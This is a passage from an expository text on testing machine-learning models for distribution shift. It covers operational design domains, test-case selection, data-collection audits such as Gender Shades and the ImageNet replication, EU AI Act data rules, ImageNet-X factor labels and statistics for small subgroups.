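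An ODD can help a team find dimensions of distribution shift because each attribute is a candidate dimension. Comparing the permitted values with the test data shows which conditions the model has not been tested in, and comparing them with the deployment data shows whether people are using the model outside its intended conditions.

Teams can take the attributes from an existing taxonomy, such as ISO 34503 for automated driving (ISO, 2023). Its top level has three categories, which Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) describes as scenery (things that don't move, such as roads and bridges), environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements (everything that moves). Each category divides further. Scenery, for example, includes zones and the drivable area, which has its own attributes. A team can work down the hierarchy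 and decide at each level how much detail it needs. Shakeri points out that people often call taxonomies like this one ODD taxonomies, but that they describe the operational domain, because the ODD differs from one vehicle to the next.

A taxonomy from one field can miss important dimensions in another. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain that a farm machine drives to do other work, such as seeding or threshing, and that this work limits its speed and route. Soil conditions, crop type and growth stage can all matter. They therefore added a seventh layer, for the work process, to a six-layer model of road traffic. They also repeatedly check the ODD against scenarios built from the seven layers to find gaps and contradictions.

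Every specification leaves some conditions unmentioned, so it needs a rule for them. Felske and colleagues describe two modes in ASAM OpenODD, an industry standard for writing ODDs. Conditions that the specification doesn't mention are inside the ODD in permissive mode and outside it in restrictive mode. Writers can choose a mode for the whole specification or for individual attributes.

Suppose the specification for a pedestrian detector doesn't mention snow. Under a permissive definition, the developers have promised that the detector works in snow, perhaps without ever testing it there. A restrictive definition rules out operating in snow until someone adds it to the specification, which gives the developers a reason to test the detector in snow first. This is safer in principle, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of forgotten conditions, because if nobody thought of snow, the car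 may have no way to detect it and will keep driving.

### Choosing which combinations to test

A specification with few attributes can still have too many combinations to test. Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together in at least one test. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, and 28 tests are enough to cover them all.

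One way to build such a set is to split the attributes into two groups of five, match each attribute in the first group with a partner in the second, and number each attribute's values from 1 to 4. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair of values for any two attributes in the first group in 16 tests. In the same tests, each attribute in the second group has the same value as its partner. This leaves only the pairs in which an attribute and its partner have different values. Another 12 tests cover these by giving one value to every attribute in the first group and a different value to every attribute in the second.

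This reduction leaves most combinations of three values untested. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes and 64 combinations of values for each, which makes 7,680. The 28 tests can cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 of these, or 44%. If a detector fails only when it is dark, it is raining and the pedestrian is wearing black, the tests may well miss the failure.

Pairwise coverage also suits conventional software better than learned models. In conventional software, a bug that depends on two settings usually appears whenever a tester combines them, so one test is enough. A learned model may fail on only some images with a given combination. If the detector misses pedestrians in 60% of rainy night images, it will pass a single test with that combination 40% of the time. On average, each value pair appears in fewer than two of the 28 tests, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Small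 counts are also a problem when a team compares groups in an existing dataset.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the related objection that combinatorial tests ignore how common each condition is. As with day and night driving, the overall score depends on the mix of cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% on 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures. Its true accuracy in Germany is about 90.7%, based on Wiesbrock's estimate that there are 3 dogs for every 4 cats there.

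Wiesbrock's solution is to attach a probability to every class of situations in the ODD and draw test cases according to those probabilities. A complex domain such as automatic train operation has too many probabilities to write down by hand, so engineers specify how common each value is on its own and describe the main dependencies, for example that skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions. An algorithm then fills in a full probability model. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of this kind worked significantly better than combinatorial ones.

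The method also has a rule for deciding how many dimensions to include. The team should keep dividing the classes until the model's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. For example, if rain makes errors at night much more common, the team should divide night-time images by weather. Wiesbrock concedes that a team can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Applying the rule also requires some idea of where the model fails, which the team may not have yet.

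Drawing tests by probability has the opposite weakness to pairwise coverage, because it seldom includes rare conditions. A random sample of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases. If that condition is dangerous, it makes more sense to test it deliberately, with enough examples to measure the error rate, and then weight the result by how common the condition is.

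### Specified conditions and the model's errors

The main objection to these methods is that developers often use machine learning because they can't specify the task. Nobody can write rules that describe every image of a pedestrian, so it may be unrealistic to expect a complete list of the conditions that affect a pedestrian detector. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, HAZOP also assumes that problems can arise only when a system deviates from its intended design. But a learned model can fail on an ordinary image in ordinary conditions.

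*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes the first of these points and adds that the limits of a system's operating conditions don't always match the limits that matter for the model's input. For example, an engineer would naturally specify an aircraft's height and angle, but the model receives only pixels.

Their experiment with a runway detector illustrates the mismatch. The ODD included limits on the aircraft's position and angle during landing. The team trained the detector only on images within these limits and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, some of which were outside them. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images. A monitor that rejected every image outside the limits caught errors on 4.6% of the test images, but it also rejected another 15.9% that the detector had handled correctly.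 These figures imply an error rate of about 22% outside the limits and 20% inside them, so the limits were almost useless for predicting errors.

This tested only part of the ODD. The written ODD also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the dataset didn't record weather or lighting, so the monitor couldn't check these conditions. When the team added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, the error rate rose, reaching 82% with the strongest noise. The position data didn't reflect the change.

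One reply to the objection is to translate the system's conditions into properties of the input. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* for a camera system that detects drones. Domain experts first described operational scenarios, which led to limits on the type and size of drone, the surroundings, the time of day and the lighting. The team then wrote a second specification for the images, with requirements for the drone's size in pixels, its position in the picture and the average brightness. A drone can enter the camera's view from any side, so the drones' positions had to be spread evenly across the image.

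When Belcaid and colleagues compared their dataset with this second specification, they found that 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image. They expected a model trained on such images to associate drones with the centre and miss those near the edges. They corrected the bias by adding background around each picture and cropping it at random, so that the drones appeared all over the image. The system-level conditions alone would not have exposed this problem, since a dataset could include every type of drone, background and time of day and still have most of the drones in the middle.

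This reply works only for properties that someone can name and measure. Position and brightness are easy, but a model may also depend on fine patterns in the pixels, such as those that differ between laboratory deepfakes and videos from social media. Dario and colleagues tried to catch some of the remaining errors with two monitors that don't need a written list of conditions. One flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges, and the other flagged unusual activity inside the detector. Together with the ODD monitor, they caught less than half of the errors on the original test images (9.7 of 20.2 percentage points) and unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images.

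## Auditing how the data were collected

A data audit examines who and what a dataset contains, how people collected it and who labelled it. It can reveal dimensions of distribution shift by showing which deployment conditions are rare or absent in the source data. A team can audit its data before it has a model, because the audit doesn't require predicting how a model might fail.

### How an audit works

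The auditor first establishes who or what the collectors sampled, who the collectors were, when and where they worked, which devices they used, and what they excluded. Groh suggests also asking which sources were available, what quality limits the collectors set, and who had the authority to assign labels. Published descriptions rarely include all of this information, so the auditor may have to read the code that filtered the data or interview the people who wrote it.

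Exclusions are easy to miss because the excluded cases leave no trace in the dataset. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out that most large collections of faces rely on face detection software to find the images. Any kind of face the software tends to miss will be scarce in the collection. Some people, such as patients who can't get to a hospital, never reach the collectors.

The auditor then counts the examples for each condition and compares the counts with the population the model is meant for. The table shows this comparison for the pedestrian detector, using a hypothetical test set of 2,000 images.

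| Condition | Images in test set | Share of test set | Expected share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1,700 | 85% | 45% |
| Day, rain | 100 | 5% | 15% |
| Night, dry | 175 | 8.75% | 25% |
| Night, rain | 25 | 1.25% | 15% |

Counting images along one dimension at a time would hide the worst gap. The test set has 200 night images and 125 images with rain, but only 25 with both. Suppose the detector makes errors on 15 of those 25. The measured error rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 79%, so rainy nights could contribute from 6 to 12 percentage points to the total error in deployment.

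The expected shares have to come from outside the dataset, for example from weather records, a hospital's patient register or the experts' estimates. They should describe the cases the model will receive. A skin clinic's patients may be much older than the people who live nearby, so a census would describe them poorly.

Each gap is a candidate dimension, which the team can test by collecting more examples and measuring the error rate on them.

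The counts can also be wrong, especially if software assigned the categories. Suppose a program labels 5% of light-skinned faces as dark and 10% of dark-skinned faces as light. If 4% of the people in a dataset have dark skin, the program will report 8.4%, about twice the true share. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) compares the ages and skin types of men and women in a face dataset using a statistical test that accounts for such errors. Some of the results changed when the test did not account for them.

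### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Reconstruction is much easier if the collectors recorded how they collected the data at the time, and several templates prompt them to do so. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection process and possible biases. Its questions include who funded the dataset and whether there are obvious tasks it should not be used for. A data statement is a similar document for language data that includes details of the speakers and annotators. A model card describes a trained model's performance, intended use and limitations.

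An auditor can compare the datasheet, which describes the source data, with the model card, which describes the intended deployment. Any condition that appears only in the model card belongs on the list of possible distribution shifts.

In practice, much of the information is missing. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. It recorded only whether each item was present, not whether it was correct.

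| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people had already used the dataset | 95% |
| Description of the examples | 92% |
| How the collectors acquired the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling procedures | 39% |
| Time frame of collection | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Uses that the creators advise against | 2% |

The items an auditor most needs are near the bottom. Rondina and colleagues looked only at the web page where users download the data, so an accompanying paper might fill some of the gaps. Their study first appeared in 2023, but more recent evidence is similar. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. Nearly all the inventories identified the model, but they often lacked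 information about its datasets and limitations.

The design of a repository affects what people document. Rondina and colleagues found that 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of those in the UC Irvine repository had links to papers or systems that used them, but none in the other two repositories did. Hugging Face and UC Irvine had a place for such links in their standard format. A repository could presumably get more creators to report collection dates by providing a place for those too.

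### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study is the best-known audit that found a gap and then measured its effect. They examined two face datasets: IJB-A, which a US government agency had released as a geographically diverse benchmark, and Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age. They sorted the people by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker".

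| Dataset | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

(A caption in the paper attributes the 4.4% to Adience, but the paper's totals for darker skin, 20.4% in IJB-A and 13.8% in Adience, show that it belongs to IJB-A.)

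IJB-A therefore had only about 22 darker-skinned women. If a program misclassified 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 17% to 59%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built the third dataset in the table to fill this gap. They needed many women and a wide range of skin types, so they chose national parliaments with a high proportion of women, in Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and in Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. The dataset has about 270 darker-skinned women. Three annotators labelled the photographs and a dermatologist had the final say on skin type, although people can reasonably disagree about such categories.

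The error rates mentioned earlier, below 1% for lighter-skinned men and up to 35% for darker-skinned women, come from tests of three commercial programs on this benchmark. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Two did best on lighter-skinned men, but *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) notes that the third did best on darker-skinned men. Grouping that program's errors by skin type alone would therefore have been misleading, because they depended heavily on the combination of skin type and gender.

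The new benchmark consisted of official portraits with steady lighting, a fixed pose and a neutral or smiling expression, so it couldn't be used to measure how the programs would perform on ordinary snapshots. Skin type was also closely tied to continent. Of the African politicians, 86% had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, so differences between the countries' portraits could in principle have contributed to the results. South Africa's parliament, where 21% of members had lighter skin, allows a comparison within one country.

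Even a well-measured gap in accuracy doesn't show which feature causes the model's errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested hair as one possible cause because most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair.

Later audits found similar patterns. *Saving Face* (2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on tasks that included estimating age and detecting smiles. With few exceptions, the programs did worst on darker-skinned people and on women. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a 2021 review of algorithm audits, also describes an audit of five image-tagging systems that performed worse on people with dark skin. Publicity seems to have led to improvements. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that the companies named in Gender Shades had updated their programs and substantially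 reduced the differences between groups. The 2018 error rates are therefore historical and a poor measure of current products.

### Skin disease

Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote that nobody could measure how accurately software detects skin cancer on different skin types without a dataset that recorded skin type. At the time, a well-known system had matched dermatologists at classifying skin cancer, but Groh notes that the paper describing it didn't report the skin tones in its test data.

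A later system did come with this information. Its test set, described earlier, had 2.7% of people in the second-darkest skin type and one person in the darkest. In a set of 1,000 people, 2.7% would be 27 people, enough for a very rough error rate. With one person, the error rate can only be 0% or 100%. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) drew attention to the same gap and called for algorithms that work across skin tones.

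In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) found that, as predicted, leading programs made more errors on dark skin. They tested the programs on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a new collection with varied skin tones and diagnoses confirmed by pathology. The programs' AUC was 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their original results.

Performance was also worse on uncommon diseases, which are more numerous in DDI than in most collections, so skin tone can't explain the whole drop. The pathology requirement may also have made the images harder, because a pathology result requires removing tissue, and doctors mostly do this when a lesion looks suspicious.

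*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds only a small effect of skin tone on DDI, which suggests that skin tone may account for a small part of the drop. It also raises the question of whether the mix of diseases matters more, citing an earlier study of a commercial remote-diagnosis system in which the mix of conditions, rather than the patients' demographics, explained the differences in error. A team that audits only skin tone might spend its whole budget on photographs of dark skin and still see a large fall in performance at a clinic with unusual diseases.

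Skin tone still has an effect, however. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), a dermatologist rated the output of SkinGPT-4, a system that describes and diagnoses skin conditions. The difference in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence because it depends on one person's ratings.

Daneshjou and colleagues found that training methods designed to make models more robust couldn't correct the biases without diverse training data. Such data are becoming easier to find. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites newer collections from sub-Saharan Africa and India.

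### Repeating the collection of ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Skin type is easy to identify once someone looks for it, but the drop in accuracy in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replication is much harder to explain.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, went back to the original sources. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the images that matched each label, with a task and instructions closely modelled on the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection of tiny images, and two graduate students did the labelling, as students had for the original dataset.

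On the new ImageNet images, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point.

Another possible cause of the drop in accuracy was overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set came with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, whereas overfitting should have left the latest models with little gain on new images. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have caused a similar drop in every model's accuracy.

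Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people had selected the images. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it as an example of its label. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates, using different rules.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
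| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The labels were correct in all three versions, yet changing the cut-off shifted accuracy by about 14 points. The result for the matched version was still puzzling, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched version should have been slightly easier, if anything.

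*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to measurement noise. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some images got high scores by luck. Suppose workers select a clear image 90% of the time and an ambiguous one 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are. If 8 out of 10 workers select an ImageNet image, it has an 86% chance of being clear, but a Flickr candidate with the same score has only a 41% chance. Matching the scores therefore lets in too many ambiguous images.

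In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set becomes a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered candidates. The weight on the intended distribution is

n / (n + α + β),

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weight is 71%, so 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered distribution. More workers would reduce the bias, but no finite number would remove it.

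Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication, which reversed the earlier ranking. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

A second explanation is that many images have more than one correct label. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug, but the standard score accepts only one answer. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that about 48% of images in the replication have several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original. When they accepted any valid label, 78 of 315 models lost less than one point, but others still lost up to 11.

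The difference between 48% and 16% is probably overstated, because separate annotation projects produced the extra labels for the two datasets. An earlier study, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, checked 1,000 images from each dataset and found several valid labels for 34.4% of those from the replication and 30.0% of those from the original. Adding the effects of the two explanations would also be a mistake, because they may overlap if workers were less likely to select cluttered images.

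Neither explanation fully describes what makes the images hard for models. Recht and colleagues suggested that object size, photographic filters and unusual poses might contribute, but did not find a short description of the difference. In a small test on CIFAR-10, the images hardest for models weren't noticeably harder for people.

An audit of data collection should also cover how the data were cleaned. A description such as "workers checked every label" would fit all three versions of the new ImageNet test set, so the auditor also needs to know how many people judged each example, how often they agreed and where the collectors set the cut-off. If the collectors kept the rejected images, the team can test the model on those too. Nobody removes confusing images before a deployed model receives them, so a strict filter creates a difference from deployment even when the source, dates and devices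 all match.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require parts of a data audit for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from the EU's AI Act with the amendments of July 2026, covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, must have suitable practices for examining how they collected the data and where it came from. They must also identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and work out how to address them.

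The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also reflect features particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. For the sepsis warning system, these might include the country, the type of ward, how late nurses enter readings, and whether an alert only informs staff or also triggers a test. Providers can meet the requirements by combining datasets, so one hospital's data can fill gaps in another's.

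Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so much depends on the intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. A provider could reduce the gaps in its data by narrowing the purpose, for example by limiting a diagnostic program to adults. But the definition also covers promotional and sales materials, so a provider that advertises the program for all patients can't easily rely on a narrower instruction manual.

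The requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric categorisation, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

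Auditors may also need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to count who is in a dataset. EU law normally restricts their use. The 2026 regulation allows it in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission was previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, and the regulation extends it to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems.

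## Labelling factors and comparing error rates

The most direct way to test a candidate dimension is to label every test example for it and compare the model's error rates between labels. If annotators mark each image as day or night, an engineer can calculate the error rate for each group. A factor is a dimension that annotators have labelled this way. The method works with any model, but unlike algorithms that group errors automatically, it requires someone to choose the factors and pay for the labels.

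### ImageNet-X

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) labelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, and a random 12,000 of its training images. They chose sixteen factors in advance: pose, background, pattern, colour, texture, shape, style, subcategory (an unusual type within the class, such as a minivan among cars), brighter lighting, darker lighting, an object that fills little of the image, an object that fills most of it, a partial view, multiple objects, another object blocking the view, and a person blocking the view.

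Annotators saw each image beside three typical images of its class, because it is hard to say how an image varies without a comparison, and ticked every factor on which it differed. The typical images were those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had labelled correctly with the most confidence. Annotators also described the main difference in free text and in one word. Only one annotator labelled each image, although several people reviewed a subset as a quality check.

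Annotators ticked pose on 80% of the validation images and background on 71%. (The paper's text gives about 80% for both, but its table of counts has the lower figure for background.) Two photographs seldom share a background, so these ticks are not very informative. To find the main difference in each image, the team used a language model to pick the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's free text. They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

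error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate on these images as on the whole set. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the factor's share of the model's errors divided by its share of all images, so a factor with a ratio of 2 is twice as common among the errors as among all images.

The table shows some results for a vision transformer, a common type of neural network, with an overall accuracy of 84%.

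| Factor | Images ticked | Images where it was the main difference | How common among the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | Less common than overall |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 | Less common than overall |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 | 2.0 to 2.1 times as common |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | 2.0 to 2.1 times as common |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 | 2.0 to 2.1 times as common |

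The conditions that vary most are therefore not necessarily the ones that cause the most errors. A team that ranked dimensions by how often they vary would start with pose and background, which most models handled well.

The harmful factors were also too rare to affect the overall score much. An error ratio of about 2 means that the transformer got roughly 33% of the texture images wrong, but these made up only about 93 of its 8,000 errors. If 30% of the images in a deployment had unusual textures, such as those of shorn sheep, and the error rates stayed the same, the total error would rise from 16% to about 21%.

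Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined more than 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses in most of them, regardless of architecture. Larger training sets helped, but training methods designed to make models more robust made little difference.

### Interpreting the error ratio

A model can have a lower error ratio than another model on a factor but a higher error rate. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) calculated the ratios for two models trained on labelled images and two trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. Texture had the highest ratio for all four. The CLIP models had lower ratios on several factors, including texture, but were much less accurate overall. One was 67% accurate, compared with 85.5% for its counterpart trained on labelled images. At those accuracies, a ratio of 1.5 for the CLIP model would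 mean an error rate of about 50%, while a ratio of 2 for the other model would mean 29%.

Changes in the ratio can mislead in the same way. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with randomly altered colours, its ratio for colour fell but its ratio for pose rose. They concluded that altering the colours made the model less robust to pose, but the ratios alone don't show this. If a model's error rate on pose images stays at 16% while its overall error rate falls from 20% to 16%, its ratio for pose rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though it handles pose as well as before.

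A high ratio does not show that the factor causes the errors, because factors tend to occur together with other features. For example, ImageNet's dog photographs vary more than average in pose and background, so a model that is good at recognising dogs will seem better at handling pose than it is. Comparing dogs only with other dogs would avoid this problem but leave fewer images for each comparison.

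### Wrong labels and missing factors

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against corrected ones from an earlier project and found that the original labels were least accurate on the factors where the best models also did worst. This weakens the finding that models do worse on these factors, because a correct answer counts as an error if the label is wrong. If 12% of labels were wrong on texture images and 6% were wrong overall, a perfect model would have an error ratio of 2 for texture.

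The annotation method may have contributed to this pattern, because annotators compared each image with typical images of its labelled class. A suspension bridge mislabelled "pier", for example, would differ from typical piers in shape. Some images marked for shape, texture or subcategory may therefore just have the wrong label. Unusual objects may also be hard for both people and models, in which case the weakness is real. Recalculating the ratios with corrected labels would help separate these explanations.

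Wrong labels also affect some models more than others. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% under the new labels, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. EVA-02 may have learned some of the original labels' mistakes.

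The list of factors could also be incomplete. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked for this using the one-word answers, and found that the most common words, such as "grass", "blue" and "top-view", all fitted one of the sixteen factors. This check could have exposed a common missing factor but probably not a rare one. None of the most common words referred to texture, so the check might well have missed texture if the team had left it off the list. The form also showed annotators the sixteen factors before asking for their own words, which probably influenced what they wrote. A better check would be to read the free text only for images the model got wrong, since harmful factors are more common there.

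In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) instead added factors to their list as they relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. Annotators raised difficult cases in a group chat, and questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun led to new factors. The drawback is that annotators then had to go back and label earlier images for the new factors.

### Current vision-language models

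Several of the weak factors still cause trouble for vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words.

**Subcategory.** In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL3 true-or-false questions about photographs of birds. It was right 99.8% of the time when it only had to tell birds from other classes of animal, but 62.5% when it had to distinguish species in the same genus, where guessing would give about 50%. Other models showed a similar decline. Distinguishing species is harder than the task in ImageNet-X, where a model has to recognise an unusual minivan as a car but doesn't have to name the type.

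*Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested how 22 models handle occlusion, using 1,365 synthetic images with partly hidden objects. The models did much worse than people, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap.

**Small objects.** Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested seven recent models on printed codes of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters half the time when they were 4.2 pixels tall in a small image, but they had to be 12 pixels tall for the same success rate in an image 8,000 pixels wide. Much of the loss happens before the model receives the image, because the service shrinks large files. When Vohra and Xu sent the models up to nine tiles cut from each real photograph along with the whole image, the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models on questions about small objects rose by 11 to 14.5 percentage points. The relevant dimension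 is the object's size after shrinking, which a label such as "small" doesn't capture. The printed codes differed in size but not in background or lighting, so testing with them isolates the effect of size better than labels on ordinary photographs can.

**Style.** Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary images, stylised depictions such as toys and drawings, and objects that can only be identified by reading text in the image. The table gives results for images with one correct label, scored against the new labels. EfficientNetV2 is a conventional image classifier.

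| Model | All single-label images (31,448) | Stylised (410) | Text needed (284) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 79.0% | 82.0% |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that all types of model struggle with stylised images. The drop is clear for EfficientNetV2, but GPT-5.4's drop of 2.3 points is well within the margin of error of about 4 points for 410 images. Images that require reading were easier than average for the two vision-language models and harder for EfficientNetV2, so the direction of a factor's effect can depend on the model.

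None of these recent tests included labels for unusual texture, so they don't show whether that weakness persists. Some of them cover conditions that ImageNet-X left out. For example, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) found that blur, poor framing and rotation in photographs taken by blind and low-vision people made household products hard for models to recognise, although sighted people could still identify them.

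### Small groups

Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 50 images with some factor. The measured error rate is 20%, and the usual 95% interval is

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 20% ± 11 points.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images. The formula also fails for very small groups. With no errors on 10 images, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true error rate were known to be exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, gives a more sensible range of 0% to 28%.

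Even ImageNet-X has too few images for some factors. Only 80 of its 50,000 validation images had a blocking object as their main difference. If the vision transformer got 26 of them wrong, its error ratio would be 2.0, but the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.7. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) mostly used only ten of the sixteen factors because the other six had too few images. Those six included both types of blocking, so an analysis can leave out a harmful factor because it is rare.

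Combining factors makes the groups even smaller. Four factors with five levels each make 5⁴ = 625 combined groups. A test set of 10,000 images would have an average of 16 per group, and many groups would have fewer. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 620 women over 80, only 6 of whom were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by age, gender and ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients.

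Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported that the vision transformer's weaknesses differed between types of object, and that style was a weakness for household goods and clothing. But style was the main difference in only 44 validation images, an average of fewer than three for each of the 17 object types they used. The findings for individual types are therefore much less certain than the overall ones.

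### False alarms

Testing many factors also produces false alarms. If no factor matters, sixteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one. Testing all 625 combined groups would produce about 31 false alarms on average.

Sutariya and Petersen handle this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With sixteen tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/16 ≈ 0.003, the next below 0.05/15, and so on. When a p-value misses its threshold, the analyst stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as inconclusive.

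Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real problems harder to detect. If a model's usual error rate is 10%, it has about a 2.5% chance of making 10 or more errors on 50 images. That result would be significant in a single test planned in advance, but not if it were the lowest p-value from sixteen tests. The correction is still needed when an analyst tests only one group but chooses it after seeing the results, because the analyst has already compared the other groups informally.

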